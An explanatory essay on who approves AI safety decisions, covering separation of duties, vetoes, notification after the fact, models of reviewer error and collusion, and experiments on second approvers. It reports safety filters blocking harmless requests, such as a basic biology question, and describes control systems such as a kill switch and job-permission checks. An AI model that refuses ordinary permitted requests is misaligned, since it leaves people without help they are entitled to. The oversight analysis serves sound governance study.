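# Who Approves AI Safety Decisions: Separation of Duties, RACI Charts, Executive Sponsors and Notification After the Fact

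## Approval, review and notification: the basic terms

Companies that build or run AI systems make decisions that affect safety, such as when to release a model or how strictly to filter its answers. They must settle who may propose a change, who reviews it, who may approve or block it, and who is only told about it. Most of their tools for this come from older fields. Accountants and computer security engineers developed separation of duties, a rule that no one person may both make a consequential change and approve it. Project managers use RACI charts, tables that show who does what in each decision. They also use executive sponsors, senior managers who give a programme money and backing. Some companies also let staff act first in urgent cases and report afterwards.

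### One decision from start to finish

A safety filter is a small AI system that reads the requests sent to a larger model and blocks those that look dangerous. Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. When the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that when its author asked "What is protein?", the system passed the question to a less capable model.

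Suppose an engineering lead wants to loosen a filter that gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.3. The lead proposes raising the limit to 0.6.

Next, engineers test both settings on 10,000 harmless requests and 500 dangerous ones (all numbers here are invented). The old setting blocks 900 of the harmless requests and misses 2 of the dangerous ones. The new setting blocks 150 and misses 8. An engineer could truthfully describe this as an 83% cut in false alarms or as four times as many misses.

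A risk reviewer then asks what those percentages mean in practice. If users send 10 million requests a day and one in a million is dangerous, the change spares about 750,000 harmless requests a day. It also lets through a dangerous request roughly every 6 days, compared with every 25 days under the old setting. The reviewer would want to know what the 8 missed requests have in common, whether another safeguard would catch them, and who picked the 500 test cases.

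No calculation settles whether that trade is worth making. Either setting leaves some residual risk, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines as the portion of risk that remains after security measures. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk, and approval is that decision. After approval, an engineer puts the new setting into the live system, and someone watches for signs that it was a mistake.

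Anthropic made a real change of this kind two months after launching Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained the filter and checked the result. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for how often the new filter catches harmful and dual-use research content, saying only that it would "still generally trigger" on it. Anthropic did not identify who approved the change.

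One person could hold two of the roles in this story. The lead who proposes the change may also choose the test cases, and even an honest lead may choose easy ones. The lead may also have the permissions to put the setting live, and so could release the change without approval. The engineer who released the change may also watch the monitoring screen, and would then have to be the first to report their own mistake. In a small company some overlap is unavoidable. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, a wiki page from a software security organisation, suggests as a minimum rule of thumb that different parties should approve an action, carry it out and monitor it. Under that rule the lead may propose the change and run the tests, as long as a reviewer can repeat them, but may not approve the change.

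The approver also needs to be able to decide on a safety change separately from a product launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the improvements that came with a new model, Fable 5.1, in September. Bundling a looser filter with a launch can make it harder for the approver to refuse the filter, because refusing may mean delaying the launch.

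### Approval, veto and advice

Approval authority is the recognised right to say yes or no to a decision. An adviser does not have this right. If the risk reviewer in the story writes that the new setting is too loose, but the lead is still allowed to release it, the reviewer has only given advice, however senior the reviewer or formal the memo.

A veto is the power to block an action without anyone else's agreement. Unlike an approver, someone with only a veto can stop the new filter but cannot order its release. Companies often give the two powers to different people. A product executive might approve releases, while a safety officer, who assesses risk and oversees safety policy, can veto them. If a policy has the safety team "review" every filter change, the team might have a veto or might only receive a copy for information. A reader can tell which only by finding out what happens when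 the team objects. RACI charts are one attempt to record which role the team has.

### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties began in bookkeeping. A clerk who both handles the cash and keeps the ledger can steal money and hide the theft with a false entry. If two people do those jobs, they would have to work together to do this. NIST's *SoD*, another glossary entry, gives the example that a person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one.

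Computer scientists took up the principle in the 1970s. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, separation of privilege, required that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys that different people, organisations or programs could hold, so that one accident or betrayal would not be enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person command for firing a nuclear weapon. Another principle, least privilege, required that each user and program have only the permissions the job needs. Under it, the engineering lead in the story could edit a test copy of the filter but not the live one. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

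David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the bookkeepers' version into computing in 1987. They argued that military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, while a business cares more about integrity, meaning that nobody changes its records wrongly or without authority. Their model made stricter demands than a second key:

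- Users may change important data only through certified procedures, never directly.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.
- The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.
- Every procedure writes a log from which an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

For the filter, this means the lead could change the setting only through a release tool, and whoever certified the tool could not use it. Professional societies and US government bodies responded quickly to the paper by sponsoring a workshop in October 1987, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes. Not everyone accepted the rules as the test of good practice. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a commercial product that many businesses used to protect financial transactions. They found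 that it separated duties in a sensible and well-defined way but failed Clark and Wilson's rules, so a company can separate duties well without matching the formal model.

Companies can enforce separation of duties in two ways, which NIST calls static and dynamic. Under a static rule, some roles conflict permanently, so an engineer who edits filters can never be a filter approver. Under a dynamic rule, the system checks for conflicts at the time of each action, so any qualified engineer may approve a change that somebody else made. Dynamic rules suit small teams, where few people understand the filter, but they also allow two colleagues to repeatedly approve each other's work.

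Neither kind of rule covers who reports to whom. Suppose the risk reviewer reports to the engineering lead, who sets the reviewer's pay and has promised customers the looser filter by Friday. Two people have signed the form, but one can punish the other for refusing, so the reviewer isn't independent. The wording of many rules permits this. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of a catalogue of US government security controls, describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", which could include two people under one manager. Separating reporting lines means the reviewer answers to someone with no stake in the change, such as a chief risk officer or a board committee. The three lines model, which auditors and regulators use, is based on that kind of independence. The drawback is that a reviewer far from the engineering team usually knows less about the filter.

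### Which changes need an approver

Changes that can affect safety, such as loosening a filter, differ in how easily a company can undo them and in whether they raise or lower risk.

| Change | How reversible it is | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Staff can pause or abandon the run, but cannot recover the money or undo what the model did during it | Raises it |
| Internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff or systems) | Staff can withdraw access quickly, but may not be able to undo the model's actions | Raises it |
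| Public release | The company can suspend a model on its own servers, but cannot recall past answers or published model files | Raises it, and exposes the most people |
| Editing a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) | Staff can restore the old text in minutes | Can go either way, sometimes unexpectedly |
| Changing a safeguard | Staff can restore the old setting, but not undo harm in the meantime | Loosening raises it; tightening lowers it |
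| Stopping a system | Staff can usually restart it, but users lose work and service | Usually lowers it |

A developer can stop a long training run at many points. In August 2026, the developer OpenAI paused work on its latest models intended for release for two weeks during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold while staff gathered more evidence from smaller ones. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any such run at the frontier, which implies that approval lapses and must be renewed.

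Internal deployment is riskier than it sounds, and it also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI had not found these failures in its tests before deployment, and it paused access. An approver who required complete evidence before allowing any internal use would never have seen them, which is an argument for approving in small steps.

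Public releases are partly reversible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company suspended the model for all users on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. The suspension could not retrieve answers that users had already received.

Changes that lower risk also need an owner, because they have drawbacks too. Before the model returned, Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity filter and acknowledged that the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Some safeguards can also damage users' trust. At launch, Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to certain requests about building AI models without telling the user. After an outcry, it made the restriction visible about a day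 after launch, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", though users' trust may take longer to restore.

### Consent before, notice after

Prior approval is consent that a person must obtain before acting. Post-hoc notification means telling those who oversee a decision only after the action is over. Ratification is a later decision to confirm or reverse an action that someone took without prior approval. Notification and ratification are easy to confuse. If the engineering lead loosens the filter at night and emails the safety officer in the morning, the officer has been notified. The officer can ratify the change only if they also have the authority to order the old setting restored.

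In the invented filter example, if approval takes two weeks, the old filter blocks about 10.5 million harmless requests that the new one would have allowed. If the lead acts first and ratification takes two weeks, the company lets through between one and two additional dangerous requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one dangerous request can lead to. Notification afterwards would be enough for a filter against rude language, but with a filter against help with biological weapons, a single miss could cause irreversible harm, even if the old setting is easy to restore.

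This suggests a rough rule that people should get consent before making changes that raise risk, but may act first when a change lowers risk and others can undo it. OpenAI's arrangements in 2026 roughly fit this rule. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, described Control Room, a system that checks whether research jobs have permission to keep using a model. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Stopping work is much easier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity after a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Restarting a paused job raises risk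 again, so under this rule it needs prior approval.

People with permission to stop a run might still not stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that one flagged run continued for about two and a half hours amid confusion over whether it should have been stopped. Emergency powers in other fields have the same problem, and their rules also set deadlines for the report and the later decision.

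Notification afterwards also depends on the report arriving. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder considered a similar approach, in which a system reliably records breaches but does not prevent them. They noted that computer designers rarely relied on this because a clever intruder could erase the traces. An engineer who can change a filter and also edit the log of filter changes could likewise erase the evidence of a change. The control that STIG Viewer reproduces addresses this by requiring that the staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its audit functions.

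## What a second approver adds and what it costs: the theory

A second approver can catch a dangerous change that the first one missed, but can also refuse a change that was fine. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985, final version 1986) compared two ways of combining the judgements of people who make both kinds of mistake. They mainly wanted to compare market economies with bureaucratic ones, but noted that the analysis also applies inside large companies.

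They called an organization a hierarchy if a proposal needs every reviewer's approval to go ahead, and a polyarchy if one reviewer's approval is enough. Let p be the probability that a reviewer approves a particular proposal. Reviewers have some skill, so p is higher for good proposals than for bad ones.

With two reviewers in a hierarchy, the proposal must pass one and then the other. If each approves it with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, it can pass the first reviewer, or fail there and then pass the second, so it goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is also the probability that the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy therefore approves more proposals, both good and bad.

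Suppose two risk reviewers assess changes to a safety filter, and each approves 20% of dangerous changes and 90% of sound ones (these numbers are also invented). If both must approve, only 4% of dangerous changes pass (0.2 × 0.2), but so do only 81% of sound ones (0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, 99% of sound changes pass, along with 36% of dangerous ones.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that the choice between requiring one approval and requiring both depends only on proposals that split the reviewers, because either rule approves what both reviewers like and refuses what both dislike. If 90 of every 100 proposals are sound, the reviewers will split on about 16 sound changes and 3 dangerous ones. Requiring both approvals blocks all of these, which is worthwhile if a dangerous change does more than about five times as much harm as a sound one does good. If only 1 proposal in 100 is dangerous,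 the harm has to be about 56 times the benefit. Changes to a filter against help with biological weapons probably exceed both thresholds, while changes to a filter against rude language might not reach even the lower one.

Requiring unanimity is harder to justify with more reviewers. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) shows that a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which a proposal with that many is, on average, worth carrying out. With the same error rates and one dangerous proposal in ten, three reviewers should have to be unanimous only if the harm is more than about 23 times the benefit. The ratio is about 100 for four reviewers and about 460 for five. Below those ratios, the company does better to let a proposal pass despite one objection.

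Sah worried especially about new ideas. Companies often ask technical, marketing and financial staff to judge a project separately, and if each group can veto it, good but unfamiliar projects may rarely survive. Almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see a market in copying technology, with Xerox the exception. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives before one of them accepted it, and the paper later became a landmark. An unfamiliar safeguard could be rejected in the same way if every department had to approve it.

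### Several people to start, one to stop

Requiring everyone's approval is the same rule as letting anyone veto. Sah and Stiglitz proved this, setting aside the resources needed to keep everybody informed. If two people must agree to release a looser filter, either of them can block it.

The formulas also apply to stopping a system that is already running. Suppose two people monitor the new filter, and each recognises a real failure with probability 0.8 and mistakes normal operation for a failure with probability 0.1. If either may switch it off, they halt 96% of failing filters but also 19% of healthy ones. If both must agree, they halt 64% of failing filters and 1% of healthy ones.

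The reason to require several people to start a system but only one to stop it is that a missed failure usually does far more harm than a needless stop, which may only interrupt service for a few hours. Nothing in the formulas themselves favours caution, and the argument would weaken, or even reverse, for a system whose sudden absence could hurt people. A veto also works only if the others hear about it. Sah and Stiglitz noted that anyone who uses one must tell the others which project they rejected. If an engineer halts the new filter and the night shift isn't told, somebody may turn it back on.

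So far each reviewer has had fixed error rates, and a worse mix of proposals has favoured the hierarchy. But when Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, reviewers in a polyarchy became stricter, because nobody would recheck what they approved. In a special case where good proposals gain as much as bad ones lose, the polyarchy then did better whenever fewer than half the proposals were good. A company can therefore get caution from stricter reviewers as well as from more approvals. The assumption of equal gains and losses fits a filter against weapons help poorly, though, so this result doesn't overturn the case for two approvals there.

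### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two people at the same company probably don't, because they may have read the same test results or share the same wrong idea of how attackers behave.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the reviewers' errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always fail together. If each misses a dangerous change with probability p, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra probability of a joint miss. The formula follows because ρ is defined as that extra probability divided by p(1 − p), the variance of one reviewer's error. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the independent figure. The second reviewer then catches 40% of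 the dangerous changes the first one missed, compared with 80% for an independent reviewer.

Correlation also means the second reviewer blocks fewer sound changes. If wrongful rejections correlate at 0.5 too, the pair passes 85.5% of sound changes, up from 81% with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer blocks no extra sound changes and catches no extra dangerous ones, so the second review only adds hours of work.

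Some measurements of this problem come from AI models used to judge other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude and Grok which answer in each pair was better. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a separate panel of ten judges, built from five smaller models with two prompt styles each, the average correlation was only 0.21, yet the panel provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges.

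Using leading models from different companies did little to help, since pairs of them correlated at 0.42, about the same as pairs from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reported that more accurate models share more errors, though in that study models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

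Weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. Hossain and colleagues combined five of them with six leading models, and the majority vote was right on 91.5% of general comparisons, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder set from safety research, the mixed panel did slightly better, at 71% against 68%. These differences are small and come from a few hundred pairs, and they don't show how strongly human reviewers' errors correlate. But companies face a similar choice with people, since an outside reviewer may make different mistakes from the engineering team and also more of them.

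### An executive who can overrule

Now suppose an executive overrules 10% of the reviewers' rejections, whether or not the change is dangerous. Two independent reviewers reject 96% of dangerous changes. Overriding a tenth of those rejections raises the share of dangerous changes approved from 4% to 13.6% (0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.136), more than tripling it. The approval rate for sound changes rises much less, from 81% to 82.9%, because the reviewers reject only 19% of them.

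A third reviewer would lower the figure only to 10.7%, and no number of reviewers could lower it below 10%. If the two reviewers' errors correlate at 0.5, overrides raise the figure to 20.8%, slightly worse than with one reviewer whose decision is final.

Such overrides are also hard to justify given the company's own reason for requiring both approvals. If one proposal in ten is dangerous, the company should require both only if the harm from a dangerous change is more than five times the benefit of a sound one. Overruling regardless of merit is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 1.8 times the benefit.

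An executive who overrules well can improve on the reviewers. If the executive reverses 60% of the rejections of sound changes but only 2% of the rejections of dangerous ones, 92.4% of sound changes and 5.9% of dangerous ones pass, which beats a single reviewer on both counts. This is hard to do, though. If the executive is exactly as skilled as the reviewers but judges each rejected change afresh, ignoring their objections, 23.2% of dangerous changes pass, because each rejected one gets another chance. To overrule well, the executive has to treat the rejection as evidence that the change is dangerous and have a good reason to think the reviewers are mistaken.

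| Arrangement | Dangerous changes that pass | Sound changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two independent reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 99% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 81% |
| The same, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% |
| Two independent reviewers, executive overrules 10% of rejections | 13.6% | 82.9% |
| Two correlated reviewers, executive overrules 10% of rejections | 20.8% | 87% |
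| Two independent reviewers, equally skilled executive ignores their objections | 23.2% | 98.1% |
| Two independent reviewers, executive overrules well | 5.9% | 92.4% |

A company can tell which kind of executive it has only if it records each override and later checks how the change turned out.

### Collusion between reviewer and reviewed

These calculations assume that reviewers honestly report what they find. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; final version 1986) examines what happens when they have a reason not to. In its model, an agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent and reports, and a principal relies on the report. For a filter change, these could be the engineering lead, the risk reviewer and the board.

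If the principal can see every payment and favour, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But the supervisor may gain by lying if favours can be hidden. In Tirole's example, a supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal would like to pay the worker less when the sample contains more faults. If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both gain when the supervisor underreports the faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In the extreme case, where the principal has no other information about quality, the reports are worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

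The favours are usually non-monetary, because cash would be easy to prove. Tirole cited research on French workplaces in which foremen covered for their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. He also noted that defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Engineers who approve each other's changes may trade one approval for another.

Collusion is easier between people who expect to go on working together. Tirole used this to explain why organisations rotate staff, hire outside auditors and impose rules that leave supervisors no discretion. All of these have drawbacks. For example, outsiders are expensive and often see less, and rigid rules prevent sensible exceptions. Tirole also pointed out that adding another layer of supervision only moves the problem, because the new supervisors need supervising too.

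Better evidence may help more. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that in one version of the three-level model, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning roughly that others can verify it. Saved test results that another engineer can reproduce are much harder information than a reviewer's opinion that a filter is safe. Verifiable evidence is less useful if the reviewer never looks at it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers deals in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all, which leaves no false report for anyone to find.

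### Relying on the other approver

Two honest reviewers may each be less careful because the other is also checking, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each has less reason to be careful because a careful review takes as many hours as it would alone, but changes the outcome only if the other reviewer misses the danger. For example, if the other reviewer misses 20% of dangerous changes, a careful review prevents only a fifth as much harm as it would alone.

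Even partial relaxation can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If two relaxed reviewers each independently miss 45% of dangerous changes, about 20% get past both, the same share that one careful reviewer would miss. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the benefit disappears when each misses 31%. Experiments and field studies offer some evidence on how much people relax.

A reviewer can be lenient without harm if the organisation plans for it. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a hierarchy should be more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because somebody else will recheck their approvals. In one of their worked cases, where bad proposals are common, the best plan is to make one reviewer strict enough to reject every bad proposal and the other lenient enough to pass every good one. The lenient reviewer then adds nothing to the quality of the decisions. In the model, the organisation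 sets both standards deliberately, but in a real company each reviewer may assume that the other is the strict one.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. He gave three reasons: one fault can defeat several guards at once (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking), and people may take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a generic security system, in *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. But such effects have to be large for an extra guard to reduce security overall. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring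 a substantial benefit.

The same goes for approvers. Suppose the engineering lead takes more risks because two independent reviewers will check each change. The lead would have to propose more than five times as many dangerous changes before more of them got through than with one reviewer.

### The case for one accountable decision-maker

A company can avoid diffusion of responsibility by giving the decision to one named person, who can't count on anybody else's check and will take all the blame for a mistake. Sah and Stiglitz mentioned a common criticism of bureaucracies, that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish individuals. A single decider is also cheaper and faster. Sah noted that a decision can lose value while people deliberate, which matters most in an emergency.

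The named person also needs to know enough to decide. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information, so an executive who signs whatever the engineering lead recommends has only formal authority. Giving the lead more real authority encourages initiative, but the executive loses control.

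With only one approver, the outcome also depends heavily on that person's ability. Sah argued similarly that governments with concentrated power have more volatile results because a single good or bad ruler matters so much. Suppose half of a company's possible approvers miss 5% of dangerous changes and half miss 35%, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A lone approver has an even chance of missing 35%. If two approvers must both agree and their errors are independent, the worst pair misses about 12%.

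However, a single decider can get much of the value of a second opinion from an adviser. A decider who hears an independent reviewer's full reasoning can choose to go ahead only when they both agree, but can also ignore a weak objection. With good motives and clear communication, one decider with a good adviser should do at least as well as two approvers. Sah and Stiglitz mostly excluded this possibility by assumption. They believed that people can never fully communicate what they know, so their reviewers could pass on only a yes or a no.

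The case for giving a reviewer a veto instead of an advisory role therefore depends on expecting the decider to misunderstand or disregard advice. An engineering lead who has promised customers a looser filter by Friday may well do so. Fear of blame is a weak restraint unless harm appears quickly and others can trace it to the decision. Customers complain within hours when a filter blocks harmless requests, but if it lets through help with a weapon, the harm may come years later, after the lead has collected a bonus and left. A single accountable person works better for frequent, reversible decisions whose results soon become visible. A second approver is more useful when a mistake could be severe and slow to appear, as long as the approver has separate information and refusals aren't routinely overruled.

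## Experiments and field studies of second-person approval

Most of the evidence on how second approvers behave comes from bribery experiments, hospital wards and software companies. The decisions there differ from a change to an AI safeguard, but the people making them face some of the same temptations and time pressure.

### Bribery games with two officials

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to agree before a piece of business goes ahead. The engineering company Siemens stressed it in internal guidelines after a bribery scandal. But in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found no theoretical analysis of whether the principle reduces corruption and no solid evidence that it does. The study therefore tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich.

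In each round of the game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, worth 5 euro cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who rejected the bribe kept only the original sum, and the rest went to the public, represented by either four other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. An official who accepted it kept the full tripled amount, then chose whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. The instructions used neutral language, with no hint of corruption.

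The same people played together for ten rounds. In any single round, officials earned most by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return, but reciprocating could bring more bribes in later rounds.

In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the choice that did not help the briber took effect, so either official had a veto.

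Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal in 25% of possible cases. Pairs did so in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it. Either member of a pair could veto a deal, so if each had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, pairs would have completed about 6%.

Much of the increase came from officials who changed their minds. In the pairs that received full bribes, both officials favoured the corrupt deal from the start in about 24% of cases, which is no lower than the rate for one official alone. In another 23%, they disagreed at first and the reluctant one gave in. The reluctant official could always have blocked the deal, but 73% of initial disagreements in these pairs ended in a corrupt deal, as did 53% in the pairs that split the bribe.

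Schikora's explanation is that two people are better than one at working out how to make money over several rounds. Pairs tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which taught the briber to pay more. Of the 132 statements in their messages, 56% were arguments for such a strategy and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised the harm, an argument for profit usually followed, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

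Other experiments have had mixed results. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side instead. Two bribers behaved no differently from one when they played only once, but they paid less in bribes when the game was repeated. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* compares these two experiments with a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues, which also found more corruption with two people. It is hard to say what makes the principle work or fail, because there are so few experiments and their designs differ so much.

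These results apply to AI companies mainly where both approvers gain from saying yes. Schikora's officials earned money from each corrupt deal and faced no boss or regulator. A risk reviewer on a fixed salary has little in common with them, but one whose bonus depends on the same launch date as the engineering lead's is much more like them, and may help the lead find good arguments for going ahead. In Tirole's model, collusion relied on secret favours, but here an ordinary bonus scheme would be enough to cause it.

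A company could ask reviewers to record a verdict before discussing a change with the lead, and keep that verdict on file even if they later revise it. If Schikora's officials had been bound by their first choices, the rate of corruption in the fully paid pairs might have fallen by about half, though people may choose differently when they know a first choice is final. Discussion also has benefits that the game left out, such as clearing up a reviewer's misunderstanding of a test result. Keeping both verdicts would let an auditor see how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction.

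### Having to explain a decision

A second approver can also affect a decision before seeing it, because the proposer knows that somebody will ask for reasons. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge and choose when they expect to explain themselves, and asked when this expectation reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

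Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

People who know what their audience thinks can agree with it, which takes less effort than weighing the evidence. Once people have acted, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors.

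Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite mixed findings on the effects of accountability. In some studies, it improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made them more likely to keep spending on failing projects, more easily distracted by irrelevant details, and too reluctant to take risks.

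Notification after the fact could therefore both help and harm. An engineer who knows that every emergency change requires a report the next morning may think harder before making one, even though nobody has to approve it first. But the engineer writes the report after acting, and so has reason to describe the change as necessary and the danger as small. This matters most if the safety officer must decide whether to ratify the change, because the engineer may be the only person who knows what happened.

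One remedy is for the engineer to note the reasons and the expected risk before making the change, which might take two minutes. Someone else can then gather the evidence for ratification. Engineers should also be able to admit that a change was a mistake without fearing for their jobs, or they may keep defending it, like Fox and Staw's insecure managers. These suggestions are inferences from general research on judgement. Defending one's past actions is common enough that engineers probably do it too, but a company would have to try the suggestions to find out how well they work.

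When approval comes before an action, people don't have to defend something they have already done, but they may still be tempted to please the approver. If everybody knows that the safety officer accepts any filter that misses fewer than 2% of dangerous requests, engineering leads have a reason to keep adjusting their tests until the result is 1.9%. Rotating the job among several qualified officers would make the approver's views harder to predict, but it would also make decisions less consistent.

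A company also has to choose whether people answer for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers compared the two for US intelligence agencies, which mostly judged analysts on process. Of the eight standards in a 2007 directive, only one concerned whether the analysts' judgements were accurate.

Judging process can be better than judging outcomes, because outcomes depend partly on luck and people can manipulate measures of them. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. But process rules can turn into rituals, in which colleagues approve each other's paperwork and put their effort into looking rigorous.

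Outcomes are an especially poor guide to the quality of AI safety decisions. Tetlock and Mellers describe what they call the self-negating prophecy, in which a correct warning looks wrong because people acted on it. If a safety officer blocks a dangerous model, no disaster occurs to show that the decision was right, but everyone can see that the launch is late. Companies therefore have to judge these decisions mostly by process, but they could also measure how often reviewers catch known flaws by occasionally slipping a flawed change into the review queue. Researchers have tested nurses in a similar way.

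### Double-checking medicines

In many hospitals, a second nurse checks certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works through the prescription, drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for instance by naming the drug.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether a second check reduces errors. They rated only three of the studies as good quality. One of these, which observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower after a double check. The second found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the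 13 studies measured harm to patients.

The study that found no significant difference was a simulation with two planted errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses in the double-check group caught both errors more often, but the results were very uncertain because the study had only 43 pairs of nurses. The two groups also handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap. Even with a double check, two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. Nurses caught both errors more often in independent checks than in primed ones.

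In later research at a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of these, and its policy explained in detail, with a flow chart, that nurses should not tell each other the answer. Nurses did a fully independent check for 36 of those doses (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

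| Setting | Measure | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on three Australian geriatric wards | Errors per 1,000 doses | 2.98 | 2.12 |
| Simulation | Share who caught the wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Simulation | Share who caught the wrong drug | 54% | 100% |
| Sydney hospital, double check required | Errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 |
| Sydney hospital, double check optional | Errors per 100 doses | 37 | 29 |

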